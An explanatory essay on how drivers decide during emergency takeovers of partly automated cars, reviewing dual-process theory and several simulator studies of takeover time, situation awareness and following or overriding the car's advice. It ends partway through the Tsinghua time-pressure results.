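# Instinctive and Deliberate Decisions in Emergency Takeovers of Self-Driving Cars

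## What an emergency takeover asks of a driver

A driving system is the hardware and software that steers, brakes and accelerates a car when switched on. The systems private buyers can get today do part of the driving, or do all of it only in certain conditions, so control has to pass between the car and a human. Most of these changes are uneventful. For example, a chime sounds as the car nears its motorway exit, and the driver takes the wheel with time to spare. In an emergency takeover, the driver takes control when a collision is only seconds away.

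In *Participants' Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off Behavior in High-Stress Situations in Simulator Studies*, Usai, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) staged an emergency takeover in a driving simulator. The car keeps to the centre lane of a three-lane highway while the driver plays Tetris on a dashboard screen. When an alarm sounds, a broken-down vehicle is ahead in the same lane, dense traffic fills the left lane, and the right lane is empty.

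Suppose the car is travelling at 120 km/h and the alarm sounds seven seconds, or 233 metres, before the obstacle, a common setting in such experiments. In the first second, the driver hears the alarm and looks up from a game while the car covers 33 metres. In the next second, the driver moves their hands to the wheel and a foot to the brake pedal, and the car covers another 33. The driver then has to work out whether the obstacle is moving and whether anything is alongside, choose between braking in lane, steering right and steering left, and act. Drivers vary a good deal, but it would be ordinary for the first real movement of the wheel or brake to come about three seconds after the alarm, when the car has already covered 100 of the 233 metres.

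### Levels 2 and 3

The car's level of automation determines whether the driver should have been watching the road before the alarm. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), published jointly by the standards bodies ISO and SAE International, sets out the usual scale, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation on every road).

At Level 2, the driving system handles both steering and speed, while the human watches the road and stays responsible throughout. *Levels of Automation*, a one-page guide from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, gives the rule as "You drive, you monitor". A person who fails to watch the road is still the driver, because the taxonomy assigns roles based on the system's design rather than what the person is actually doing.

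At Level 3, the driving system does all the driving in specified conditions, such as a traffic jam on a motorway, and the human may look away from the road. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, the human has "no obligation to monitor the driving environment" but must hold a licence and remain available to resume driving. NHTSA describes Level 3 technology as not widely available to buyers.

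Level 2 leads to emergency takeovers because the driver may get no warning. The system can fail to respond to a stopped vehicle and keep driving. The taxonomy does not count a brief lapse like this as a system failure if it stems from the limits of the design. Researchers call such lapses silent failures, and *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) is one of several recent papers on displays that could help drivers catch them. The driver is supposed to watch the road and step in, but attention drifts. According to a newsletter essay, *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an automated drive can go from safe to fatal in ten seconds or less, while a driver who has mentally tuned out can easily need tens of seconds to understand the road situation again.

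At Level 3 the driver is allowed to be reading when a problem starts, so the driving system has to keep driving for a while after it sounds the alarm. The taxonomy gives this time only as "at least several seconds". That may be enough for a driver who only has to look up, but too little for one who must also make sense of a confusing scene. Some problems come without an alarm. In the taxonomy's example of a burst tyre, the driver has to notice from the way the car handles that something is wrong.

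A car at any level may have automatic emergency braking, which is not part of the scale because it acts only for a moment. A driver who looks up in an emergency may therefore find the car already braking.

### Speed and quality

Standards writers call the alarm a "request to intervene". SAE defined it in an early summary of the levels of driving automation as a notification that the human "should promptly begin or resume performance of the dynamic driving task". Most researchers call it a "takeover request". The time budget is the time between that request and the moment the system stops driving or the car reaches the hazard.

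Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and found that research groups use "takeover time" for different intervals. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues measure until the first conscious input, which experimenters usually detect as a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed past 10 per cent. They chose this later point because drivers take about as long to get their hands back on the wheel in one scene as in another, which suggests something close to a reflex. The later threshold is better, but it doesn't prove that the driver thought before acting, since a driver can cross it by jerking the wheel at the sound of the alarm without checking the mirrors.

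Before choosing what to do, the driver needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the car, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. On the simulated highway, the driver must see the vehicle ahead, understand that it has stopped, and foresee that a car now behind in the left lane will be alongside by the time the steering takes effect.

Drivers can take over quickly and still respond badly, as the simulator study shows. One group of eight drivers had the fullest set of cues, with a red wall drawn over the busy left lane and a green arrow pointing to the empty right one. Three of them still steered left and hit the traffic, two immediately and one after looking around. Usai and colleagues suggest that some drivers traded accuracy for speed, but they also allow that the three may have missed the cues, ignored them or failed to understand them. It may also matter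 that the cues vanished as soon as the driver took over, so drivers who took the wheel early had less time to see them. Three people are too few to establish the cause, and the paper presents their cases as individual observations.

Researchers have mostly judged takeovers by what the car does afterwards, such as how hard it brakes or how near it comes to a collision. These measures can conflict. Liang and colleagues cite one study that treats a wide margin before collision as a sign of a good takeover, and an objection from another study that drivers often get that margin by braking abruptly. A driver can also carry out the wrong manoeuvre smoothly. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) make the more basic criticism that such measures leave out the decision that comes before steering and braking.

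### Fast and slow thinking

In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2003) distinguishes two modes of thinking, System 1 and System 2. The labels come from *Individual differences in reasoning* (Stanovich and West, 2000). System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, works by association and habit, and often involves emotion. System 2 is slow and effortful, takes one step at a time, and can follow rules. In these terms, an intuitive decision is a fast choice made from habit, reflex or recognition, without comparing options. A deliberate decision is slower, because the person compares options and their likely results.

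System 2 also checks what System 1 suggests, but only loosely. Kahneman illustrates this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, almost everyone first thinks of 10 cents. The answer is 5 cents, and 47 of 93 Princeton students got it wrong even though they were under no time pressure. The checking gets worse when the mind is busy, because effortful tasks disrupt one another. People holding a string of digits in memory are much more likely to answer another question with whatever comes to mind first. A driver who has just stopped playing a game and is trying to make sense of the road has a similarly busy mind.

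Driving uses both instinctive and deliberate thinking. An experienced driver brakes for red lights without reflection, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) lists a left turn into heavy traffic among the activities that need System 2, the deliberate mode. The highway scene calls for both modes at once, because braking for a stopped vehicle is habit but judging a gap in the next lane takes attention.

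Some psychologists find the division into two systems too neat. Evans and Stanovich (2013) are dual-process theorists, but they distance themselves from broad theories that tie a long list of attributes to each system, so that fast thinking must also be emotional, unconscious and prone to error. In their narrower version, rapid Type 1 processes supply a default response, which stands unless Type 2 reasoning intervenes. The defining features of Type 2 reasoning are hypothetical thinking ("what if I go right?") and the load it places on working memory. Kahneman treats the ease with which a thought comes to mind as a continuum, along which practice can move a skill from laborious to nearly effortless.

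If speed does not define the kind of thinking, readers of takeover experiments cannot tell from a driver's response time whether the decision was instinctive or deliberate. One driver may briefly compare two lanes and choose within one second, while another may take four seconds and still act on the first impulse.

### When intuition deserves trust

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two co-workers studied the commanders of firefighting companies, who must make grave decisions with no time to list their options. The commanders usually thought of only one course of action, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plausible action, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If it had a flaw they adjusted it, and if they could not adjust it easily they considered the next most plausible action. Klein calls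 this recognition-primed decision making. It is fast and often very good, but it does not fit neatly into the two-system picture, because the recognition is automatic and the imagined trial is deliberate.

In their 2009 article, Klein, an admirer of expert intuition, and Kahneman, who spent much of his career documenting its failures, tried to find out where they disagreed. They disagreed much less than they had expected. Both accept Herbert Simon's definition, "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition", and both conclude that recognition is reliable only under two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough that the cues a person picks up predict what happens next, and the person must have had a long time to learn those cues, with quick and unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler describe a similar consensus in *Expertise in Decision Making*. Because people have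 no inner sign that distinguishes a sound intuition from a bad one, Kahneman and Klein advise judging an intuition by the surroundings and the person's history of practice, rather than by the person's confidence.

Drivers get little practice at emergency takeovers. A driver may go years without one, and getting through one safely teaches the driver little about whether another choice would have been better. Emergency takeovers also have little regularity, at least where the car is concerned. The cause may be a failed radar sensor or a situation outside the system's limits, and the two can look alike from the driver's seat.

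Most drivers have met stationary vehicles, brake lights and closing gaps thousands of times, with immediate feedback. Kahneman and Klein use the phrase "fractionated expertise" for people who have real skill in some of their tasks and none in neighbouring ones, which they regard as normal among professionals. The phrase seems to fit drivers too. A driver may have excellent intuition about a stopped lorry but very poor intuition about what the car was doing or is about to do, and cannot feel where the skill ends. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a very tall building whose supports had unexpectedly lost some of their protection against heat. The crews had plenty of experience of fires but no opportunity to learn how that one would behave.

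### Rational choice when thinking costs distance

It is tempting to equate deliberate with rational and intuitive with irrational. That is a mistake. A choice is rational if it has the best expected result on the information available to the person choosing. For each possible action *a*, one takes the states *s* that the world might be in, weights the value of the result in each by its probability, and adds them up:

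EV(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *v*(*a*, *s*)

The rational action is the one with the highest total. The outcome doesn't determine whether a choice was rational, so a rational choice can still end in a crash. Under this definition, a person can arrive at the rational action by calculation or by habit.

Drivers don't make this calculation at the wheel. Simon proposed in the 1950s that real decision makers have only bounded rationality, meaning that they choose as well as limited time, information and attention allow. In his model, they "satisfice" by taking an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Klein's fire commanders do this when they stop at the first workable plan.

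The danger of thinking longer is easy to calculate. If a car is travelling at 120 km/h when the alarm sounds, and a stopped vehicle is five seconds (167 metres) ahead, hard braking on a dry road at 8 metres per second squared will stop the car in 69 metres. The driver can therefore begin braking as late as 2.9 seconds after the alarm. A driver who begins half a second later than that hits the vehicle at 59 km/h, and one who begins a full second later hits it at 83 km/h.

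Now suppose the driver reaches that 2.9-second mark without knowing whether the right lane is free, and that finding out would take one more second. If the lane proves to be free, the driver can try to steer round the obstacle. If it does not, the driver brakes too late and crashes at 83 km/h. Even with an 80 per cent chance of a free lane, the check swaps a certain stop for a one-in-five chance of a severe collision. Braking at once is the better choice, and a driver who brakes from sheer habit has made it. (A lorry close behind would change the sum, and the driver may not know about the lorry either.)

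With seven seconds instead of five, the last moment for braking moves to 4.9 seconds. A driver who is ready to act at three seconds then has nearly two to spare, enough to glance at the neighbouring lane and still brake in time. Swerving left without looking is therefore a poor choice, even if it feels natural. Whether the same quick, rough decision is rational can thus depend on how much time the driver has.

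### The claim and its three parts

A plausible claim about emergency takeovers runs as follows: with seconds to spare, drivers fall back on intuition and trust their own choice over the car's, because they have had no time to understand why the car gave up or what it recommends. Zhang and colleagues come near to its opening words when they write that drivers in emergencies often rely on System 1 thinking, which can lead to irrational decisions. But the claim bundles together three statements, any of which could be true without the others:

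1. Hurried drivers stop deliberating.
2. Hurried drivers prefer their own choice to the car's.
3. Hurried drivers prefer their own choice because they do not understand the car's reasons.

To tell whether drivers have stopped deliberating, it would be better to test whether their choices still depend on facts a deliberating driver would use, such as how often the car's advice is right. Fast responses alone would not establish that deliberation has stopped, for the reasons Evans and Stanovich give.

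A driver who cannot deliberate does not necessarily prefer their own judgement. Doing what the car suggests is also quick and effortless, and Kahneman and Klein note that people tend to become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, a tendency known as automation bias. The driver may follow the car's suggestion by default, or may freeze and make no choice. To show that drivers prefer their own choice, an experimenter would have to find that they reject the car's recommendation, or override it (take control when the system did not ask them to), more often as the time budget shrinks.

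The claim that drivers reject the car's advice because they don't know its reasons is the hardest to test. A hurried driver usually understands neither the road nor the car, and either gap could produce the same swerve. An experiment would have to vary what drivers know about the car's reasons while keeping the time budget and the view of the road constant. If a bare instruction to brake worked as well as an explanation, it would be very unlikely that drivers had rejected the advice because they didn't know the reasons for it.

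## Hands on the wheel before the scene is understood

The early takeover experiments are mainly relevant to the first of these statements, that hurried drivers stop deliberating. The car gave no recommendation in any of them, so they cannot show whose judgement a driver prefers. Researchers can still use them to compare how soon drivers move, how much of the scene they have taken in, and whether they choose a manoeuvre that would work.

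### Ready hands, late brakes

In *What determines the take-over time?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) tested 89 drivers in a moving simulator at the carmaker Daimler. The car followed an SUV along a motorway at 120 km/h while the drivers typed short texts and searched the internet on a screen in the centre console. They controlled it with a rotary knob, which kept their eyes busy but took little manual effort. Twice the car requested a takeover 12 seconds before reaching an obstruction, which gave everyone ample time.

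The third request, after 26 minutes, was an emergency. The SUV pulled out of the lane 50 metres before a broken-down vehicle, the alarm sounded, and the car began to brake gently. A driver who did nothing would crash between 4.9 and 6.6 seconds later, depending on how closely the car had been following the SUV. A convoy filled the left lane, so only braking would prevent a collision. Zeeb and colleagues had switched off the car's collision-avoidance systems and designed the scene so that some drivers would fail.

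The researchers used video of the last minute before the alarm to count each driver's glances at the screen and time the longest spell without looking at the road. A clustering algorithm sorted the drivers into three groups based on these two measures. The groups did not differ reliably in age, yearly mileage or experience with driver assistance.

| Group | Drivers | Glances at the road in the last minute | Longest spell with eyes off the road | Average time from alarm to braking |
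|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 33 | 11.8 | 8.6 s | 1.63 s |
| Medium risk | 36 | 4.7 | 20.8 s | 1.86 s |
| High risk | 20 | 1.1 | 44.4 s | 2.31 s |

Drivers who had been looking away took 0.69 seconds on average to look at the road, and drivers touched the wheel after 1.14 seconds. Neither time differed reliably between drivers who had stared at the screen for most of a minute and those who had looked up every few seconds, but the drivers who had stared at the screen braked later.

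In the high-risk group, 45 per cent of drivers crashed, compared with 15 per cent in the low-risk group, although the difference across all three groups narrowly missed statistical significance. All but two of the crashes in the experiment were with traffic in the left lane. Most of the drivers who crashed had therefore avoided the broken-down vehicle but steered into a lane that had no room for them. Some may have done so because they started to respond late, but measuring how quickly they put their hands on the wheel would not have revealed the mistake.

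### A model of the takeover

Zeeb and colleagues explain the result with a model in which two processes run in parallel. When the alarm sounds, the driver looks to the road and moves their hands and feet to the controls. The researchers call the end of this movement "motor readiness" and regard it as mostly reflexive. As soon as their eyes reach the road, the driver also begins to pick out what matters, fit it into a mental picture of the traffic, and select an action. The processes can overlap because reaching for a wheel and making sense of a scene draw on different resources, an idea also found in threaded cognition, a theory of multitasking.

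One can write the model as a sum:

*T* = max(*M*, *G* + *C*) + *A*

Here *T* is the takeover time, *M* the time needed to get hands and feet into place, *G* the time to the first look at the road, *C* the time spent perceiving, understanding and choosing, and *A* the time needed to carry out the first input. If *G* + *C* is longer than *M*, moving the hands faster does not shorten *T*. Zeeb and colleagues argue that this is usually the case. Their groups looked up and reached for the wheel equally fast but braked at different times, so the difference must come from *C*.

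The argument relies on elimination, since nobody measured *C* directly. The researchers timed the drivers' hands, but braking required a foot. In earlier studies they cite, drivers had a foot on the pedal after about 1.5 seconds. That is close to the low-risk group's 1.63 seconds, so for attentive drivers movement may have mattered as much as thought. Foot movement does not explain the high-risk group's 2.31 seconds well. The drivers were also grouped by their own habits, and someone who ignores the road for 44 seconds may differ from other people in ways the questionnaire missed.

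Even if *C* is the part that varies, a driver with a long *C* may have spent the time finding the obstacle, or looking for traffic that a more watchful driver would already have noticed, rather than weighing options.

In *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016), Zeeb and colleagues avoided self-selection by randomly assigning 79 drivers to different tasks. At the takeover, some were writing an email, some were reading the news, some were watching a video, and a small control group had nothing to do. Again the groups did not differ reliably in how fast they reached for the wheel. A side wind then pushed the car for ten seconds. The news readers and video watchers strayed an average of 28 to 29 centimetres from the lane centre, compared with 20 centimetres for the control group. The email writers rated their task the most distracting but did not do reliably worse than the control group.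 None of these takeovers was urgent, and over a third of the drivers let the full four seconds run out before they intervened.

In a later experiment with 95 drivers, *Why is steering not the same as braking?*, Zeeb and colleagues this time used urgent situations and had drivers read on a tablet, either held in their hands or mounted in front of them. When a gust of wind required steering, drivers holding the tablet touched the wheel after 2.19 seconds, compared with 1.48 seconds for those with the mount. They also looked at the road later (1.32 seconds against 0.95). About a third of those holding the tablet put it down before doing anything else, and they took two seconds to look up and three to touch the wheel. In the model's terms, *M* was now long enough to affect takeover time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, likewise found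 shorter average takeover times when drivers had no handheld device, and also when they had no visual task. The claim that thinking determines takeover time is therefore best supported for drivers whose hands are free.

The same experiment included an emergency that called for braking, in which another vehicle cut in and slowed down. Mental load made hardly any difference to how quickly drivers braked. Drivers with no task braked after 2.8 seconds on average, readers after 3.1, and drivers searching the text for spelling errors after 3.0. Zeeb and colleagues suggest that drivers have practised braking for a car ahead enough to do it by reflex, and that busy drivers brake to gain time. They concede that they cannot tell from this experiment whether load mattered little because braking is easy or because a car cutting in is obvious. If they are right about braking, though, drivers may press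 the brake before they have decided what to do about the hazard, so the time to that press may not measure how long the decision takes.

### Right choices with half the picture

The model assumes that drivers base their choices on what they have understood. In *Take over!*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) examined that link at Delft University of Technology by taking away the wheel and pedals. Their 32 participants, mostly men in their twenties, watched animated clips from the driver's seat of an automated car travelling at 100 km/h in the middle of three lanes.

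Twelve clips contained no hazard and lasted 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. The other sixteen lasted 1, 3, 6 or 9 seconds and ended with a stationary car about 20 metres ahead, too close for the participant's car to stop. After each clip, participants had five seconds to choose between "evade left", "evade right", "brake only" and "no need to take over". If cars blocked both neighbouring lanes, the right answer was "brake only", to soften the crash. Participants then rated the danger and rebuilt the scene in a top-down view, placing each car they remembered and marking whether it was faster or slower than their own.

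For clips of 3 to 9 seconds, participants were right about 95 per cent of the time when there was no hazard and 75 to 80 per cent of the time when there was one. They did worse on both kinds of clip at 1 second. But the effect of clip length on the hazard choices was too small to be statistically reliable, and Lu (2020) reports in *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* that accuracy was only 75 per cent even at 9 seconds. Across all the hazard clips, 76 per cent of answers were right. These averages imply that participants got at least 60 per cent of them right after 1 second, about twice the rate expected from random clicking.

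One second is far too little time to take in the traffic. In an earlier experiment that Lu describes, people's recall of the number of cars kept improving until they had watched for 7 to 12 seconds. Participants who watched the hazard clips for longer also rebuilt the scene much better, but their choices improved little. This was partly because the cars that blocked an escape route became apparent only near the end of the clips, so the extra seconds gave participants little useful information for their choice.

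Across participants, accuracy of choice had almost no correlation with errors in the number of cars (0.01) or their positions (−0.07), but a moderate correlation with errors in their speeds (−0.43). People who made fewer speed errors tended to choose better. A driver needs to know the other cars' speeds to foresee whether a gap will stay open, so this may be the part of situation awareness that matters. With 32 people, however, all three correlations are imprecise.

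When a car blocked the right lane and the left lane was free, participants correctly chose to steer left 99 times, but in almost half of those cases they omitted the blocking car when they rebuilt the scene. In the mirror-image clips, participants who wrongly chose to brake remembered the blocking car slightly more often than those who correctly steered right (74 per cent against 69).

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that drivers must understand the scene before they decide. That view comes from the psychologist Mica Endsley, whose 1995 model makes situation awareness a prerequisite for good decisions, and it remains common. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, a recent eye-movement study, assumes that drivers must rapidly rebuild their awareness to make critical decisions. Taken strictly, the view implies that drivers who understand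 more should choose better, and that a driver who steers left because the right lane is blocked should know that it is blocked.

A defender of the strict reading can argue that the test was flawed. Participants rebuilt the scene only after they had made their choice and rated the danger, so they may have known about the car and forgotten it. They also had to turn a view through a windscreen into a view from above. Counting every car on the road is unfair to drivers who sensibly ignore distant ones, although that doesn't explain why participants left out the car in the next lane.

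Lu and colleagues think that time pressure may have led to "instinctive decision-making outside of conscious recall". They also mention habit, such as always overtaking on the left. Their counts give little support to a general left-side habit, because participants who could go either way chose right 59 times and left 33. About half of the participants came from abroad, though, so their habits may have differed. Luck does not explain the choices either, because if participants had no idea which side was open, many of them should have steered right in the clips where only the left was free, and nobody did.

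A simpler explanation is that the drivers saw a gap. A driver who notices an empty lane on the left has a workable way out and doesn't need to check the right. Drivers who satisfice in this way, taking the first option that is good enough, would choose well from a partial picture of the scene but score poorly when later asked about all of it. If this explanation is right, drivers do understand before they decide, but they need to understand very little, so they may not need a warning long enough to rebuild the whole scene.

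Only 16 of the Delft participants' 498 answers to hazard clips would have sent the car into a blocked lane, the mistake that caused most of the crashes at Daimler. Their most common error was braking when there was room to steer. But they had been watching the road with nothing else to do, and the scene stood still while they answered. Lu and colleagues still consider 75 to 80 per cent accuracy low enough to recommend that carmakers automate the decision where they can.

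### Following the car in front

Louw, Merat and Jamson (2015), in *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving*, tested sixteen drivers aged 19 to 26 on a desktop simulator in Leeds. The simulated car travelled behind a lead vehicle in the middle lane. The lead vehicle changed lane and revealed a stationary car 6.5 seconds ahead, and at the same moment the automation switched off with a beep. When the drivers were free to pass on either side, they went the same way as the lead vehicle in 95.8 per cent of trials.

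The researchers then told the drivers to steer right if the stationary car was red and left if it was green. This rule matched the lead vehicle's direction in some trials and conflicted with it in others. The drivers followed the rule in every matching trial and in 98 per cent of the conflicting ones. The rule did not measurably delay their first movement of the wheel.

Copying the car in front takes little effort and is often a good choice, since its driver has presumably checked the lane. The same people ignored that cue almost every time they had a reason to, so their copying in the free trials doesn't show that hurried drivers follow the nearest cue without thinking. Within the 6.5 seconds, they held an arbitrary rule in mind and applied it despite a strong pull in the other direction, which looks more like Type 2 reasoning than reflex.

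The experiment made this easier than a real emergency would. The drivers learned the rule beforehand, knew roughly what was coming, and faced it repeatedly. Matching a colour to a direction is also much easier than judging a gap. The result shows that a driver with several seconds can act on a simple instruction, but it does not show that the driver can compare two lanes in that time.

After a minute of automated driving, drivers began to steer later than in manual driving and then moved across with more sideways force, even if they had been watching the road the whole time. Louw and colleagues think that drivers who had been reading aloud from a tablet "simply responded to the beep". The researchers infer this from rough handling, but the difference in sideways force between readers and watchers was not statistically significant. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle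 Avoidance Behavior* similarly reports that drivers with less time to take over reacted sooner but controlled the car more harshly.

### Emotion before thought?

All of these researchers inferred the decision from what drivers did or remembered afterwards. Dargahi Nobari, Albers and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling driver-vehicle interaction in automated driving*, tried to observe it as it happened, from the driver's bodily responses. They proposed that emotional and cognitive processes run in parallel between perceiving a hazard and responding to it, and asked which becomes active first.

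The researchers recruited 38 students in Dortmund and analysed data from 33. Each student watched the road while a simulated Level 2 car drove through a city in poor light at up to 50 km/h. A pedestrian came into view on the pavement. Five seconds later, the automation switched off with a short beep as the pedestrian crossed the road about 42 metres ahead, leaving the student about three seconds to avoid a collision. A wristband recorded heartbeat and skin conductance, and glasses recorded pupil width. The researchers treated lower heart rate variability (the variation in the intervals between beats) and higher skin conductance as signs of emotion, and wider pupils as a sign of mental effort.

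In students who started calm, the signs of emotion came first. One student's heart rate variability fell four seconds before the automation switched off, and the pupils began to widen about three seconds later. Dargahi Nobari and colleagues conclude that emotional processing is faster than thinking, and suggest that it prepares the body to act while slower thinking works out the odds. They report the same order in students who were already tense, but acknowledge that the exact onset is hard to pinpoint in people whose emotions and thoughts were active from the start.

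The measurements are too imprecise to establish that instinct acts before reason, although the finding fits that popular idea. The researchers calculated heart rate variability over ten-second stretches, which makes it hard to time a change to within a second or two. They also say that skin conductance lags behind emotion by one to five seconds. One criterion for placing students in the calm group was heart rate variability that started high and then fell, so the fall in that group is partly a result of the sorting. Pupil widening is also ambiguous. Lu and colleagues measured it in Delft as a sign of stress or arousal, while Dargahi Nobari and colleagues treated it as a sign of thought.

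Even a clear result would not show that emotion made the choice, because a driver may feel alarm first and still choose by looking for a gap. To show that, an experimenter would have to find that drivers with stronger or earlier alarm chose differently. The Dortmund analysis covered the timing of the signals but did not assess whether each student responded well.

*Highly automated driving*, a recent study of visual attention and mental control, tested drivers' abilities and related them to the likelihood of a collision during a takeover. Working memory was the most important predictor of success. Evans and Stanovich treat the load on working memory as a defining feature of deliberate reasoning, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that hurried drivers act on reflex alone. But drivers with greater inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a first response, were more likely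 to crash. Perhaps some of them suppressed an impulse that would have prevented the crash, or spent too long checking it. The study compares different people, so it cannot show what any one driver was thinking, but it does not support a simple rule that restraining instinct more makes a takeover safer.

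## Choosing in half a second: the Tsinghua experiments

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gave drivers advice, which the earlier experiments had not done, and varied how long they had to respond. A synthetic voice recommended one of two actions, and the driver had to choose between them, sometimes within half a second. The project had four parts: a survey of how much people value each choice, an experiment without a time limit, an experiment with one, and a small trial of alerts meant to prevent poor choices.

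### What each choice is worth

The online survey collected 315 usable responses from people across China. It described three situations. In the collision task, the car reaches an intersection where another vehicle may be coming from the side, hidden in the driver's blind spot. The driving system recommends avoiding or not avoiding. Avoiding prevents a crash if the vehicle is there and wastes time if it isn't. In the overtaking task, traffic ahead is slow, and the recommendation depends on whether anything is coming up behind on the left. In the route task, the driver picks the longer or the shorter of two unfamiliar roads, either of which may be faster.

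Participants rated every combination of advice and choice from −10 (the worst loss) to 10 (the greatest gain), assuming that the driving system was always right. Their rating for avoiding when advised not to is therefore in effect a rating for avoiding when nothing is coming. The averages were as follows.

| Driver's choice | Car advises avoiding, overtaking or the short route | Car advises the opposite |
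|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Do not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |
| Overtake | 3.92 | 0.55 |
| Stay behind | −2.74 | 3.72 |
| Short route | 3.59 | −0.22 |
| Long route | −1.92 | 4.15 |

The overtaking ratings are the opposite of what one would expect. Pulling out against the car's advice is the only choice in that task that could cause a crash, yet its rating is slightly positive, while staying behind a slow vehicle when the way is clear loses 2.74 points. The two figures may have been swapped by mistake. If so, the swap happened before the researchers calculated how strongly people favour one action over the other, because their result (3.49) fits only the printed order. But people may have meant the ratings they gave, since they had read in the questionnaire that an accident while overtaking was very unlikely.

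The instructions also shaped the ratings by telling participants that the collision task was the riskiest and the route task the safest, and asking them to take this into account. Unsurprisingly, the collision task drew the highest and lowest ratings. Each end of the scale also covered very different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues describe the ends as extremes such as causing or saving a life, "or significant time savings or losses". Placing a death and a long delay at the same point on the scale will understate how much worse a fatal crash is.

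### Two measures of gain

From these ratings the researchers built two measures of how well a driver chooses. Actual Achieved Gain (AAG) adds up the value of the choices the driver made:

AAG = Σ [*p* × PG(*d*, *v*) + (1 − *p*) × PG(*d*, *v′*)]

The sum runs over all of a driver's decisions in a task. For each decision, *d* is what the driver chose, *v* is what the car advised, *v′* is the opposite advice, and *p* is the car's accuracy. PG is the perceived gain, the average rating from the survey. If the car advises "avoid" and the driver avoids, the perceived gain is 5.57 with probability *p*, when the car is right, and 0.25 with probability 1 − *p*, when there is nothing to avoid.

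Optimal Perceived Gain (OPG) is the largest total the driver could have reached with the same advice:

OPG = max over *d* of Σ [*p* × PG(*d*, *v*) + (1 − *p*) × PG(*d*, *v′*)]

This is the expected-value rule for rational choice, with survey ratings as the values. The researchers judge how poor a decision is by the difference between the two measures, as a percentage of the optimum.

The name Actual Achieved Gain is misleading, because the formula as written depends on the driver's choice, the car's advice and the car's stated accuracy, not on whether a vehicle was really coming. A driver who makes a sensible choice and is unlucky therefore loses nothing. Whether the researchers kept to this rule becomes important later.

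### When rejecting the advice is rational

Suppose the car in the collision task advises "do not avoid". The driver can follow the advice or override it by avoiding anyway. The ratings give an expected value for each choice.

| Car's accuracy | Avoid anyway | Do as advised |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 5.57 = 2.38 | 0.60 × 2.77 + 0.40 × (−3.96) = 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.90 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 5.57 = 0.78 | 0.90 × 2.77 + 0.10 × (−3.96) = 2.10 |

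At 60 per cent accuracy, overriding the car is clearly better. At 90 per cent, doing as advised is better. To find where the answer changes, compare what is at stake in each case. If the car is wrong, avoiding beats not avoiding by 5.57 − (−3.96) = 9.53 points. If the car is right, avoiding costs 2.77 − 0.25 = 2.52 points. The two options are equal when

*p* = 9.53 ÷ (9.53 + 2.52) = 0.79

So a driver who hears "do not avoid" should avoid anyway if the car is right less than about 79 per cent of the time. By the same arithmetic, a driver who hears "avoid" should do so unless the car is right less than about 21 per cent of the time.

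A driver who overrides a fairly accurate car may therefore be reasoning well, and a driver who avoids by reflex will often make the same choice. But the 79 per cent threshold is only as reliable as the ratings behind it, which make a failure to avoid less than four times as bad as a needless delay (9.53 against 2.52). Few people would weigh the two that way at a real intersection. If the stakes in the crash were 100 times those in the delay, the threshold would rise to 99 per cent, and overriding a 90 per cent accurate car would be rational. Much of the caution classed as irrational under the 79 per cent threshold could be sensible for people who consider a crash far worse than a delay.

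The threshold also concerns how often the advice "do not avoid" is right, which may differ from the car's overall accuracy. Zhang and colleagues chose not to separate false alarms from misses, reasoning that drivers perceive accuracy as a single figure. But suppose a vehicle is coming one time in ten, and the car is equally likely to err whether or not one is coming. Then "do not avoid" from a 60 per cent accurate car is right 93 per cent of the time, and a driver who knew this would have to reconsider overriding it, at least going by the survey's ratings.

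### With time to think

In the first driving experiment, 54 people watched the view from a simulated car on a 27-inch monitor. At the start of each trial, the voice announced that the driving system was 60, 90 or 99 per cent accurate. The car then drove itself at up to 30 miles per hour for 15 to 60 seconds before the voice described the task and recommended an action. The picture froze until the driver pressed one of two keys. Each driver did this 36 times and never learned the outcome of any choice.

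Drivers with no time limit fell 15.4 per cent short of the optimum on average. They followed the car more often when they believed it to be more accurate, with the clearest increase between 60 and 90 per cent accuracy. In the collision task, they also chose to avoid less often as accuracy rose. One would expect these results from people who deliberate. Some drivers explicitly described deliberating, including one who assigned a profit to each task and tried to maximise the total.

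Drivers could still have gained more. On the survey's ratings, when the car's stated accuracy was 90 or 99 per cent, the best choice in all three tasks was to follow it every time. Drivers followed it less often than its stated accuracy, as though a system that is right nine times in ten should be followed no more than nine times in ten. They could not tell which recommendations were wrong, since in the collision task the vehicle that mattered was in the blind spot, so rejecting some at random only reduced their gain.

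### Against the clock

The second driving experiment used another 54 people and the same monitor, keys and tasks. This time the voice always gave the accuracy as 90 per cent, and drivers had 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to choose. They practised until they had met the limit five times running, which took nine trials on average. With the 0.5-second limit, they responded in 0.45 seconds on average.

| Time to choose | Average shortfall from the optimum |
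|---|---|
| No limit | 15.4% |
| 2.5 s | 24.4% |
| 1.5 s | 38.4% |
| 0.5 s | 48.8% |

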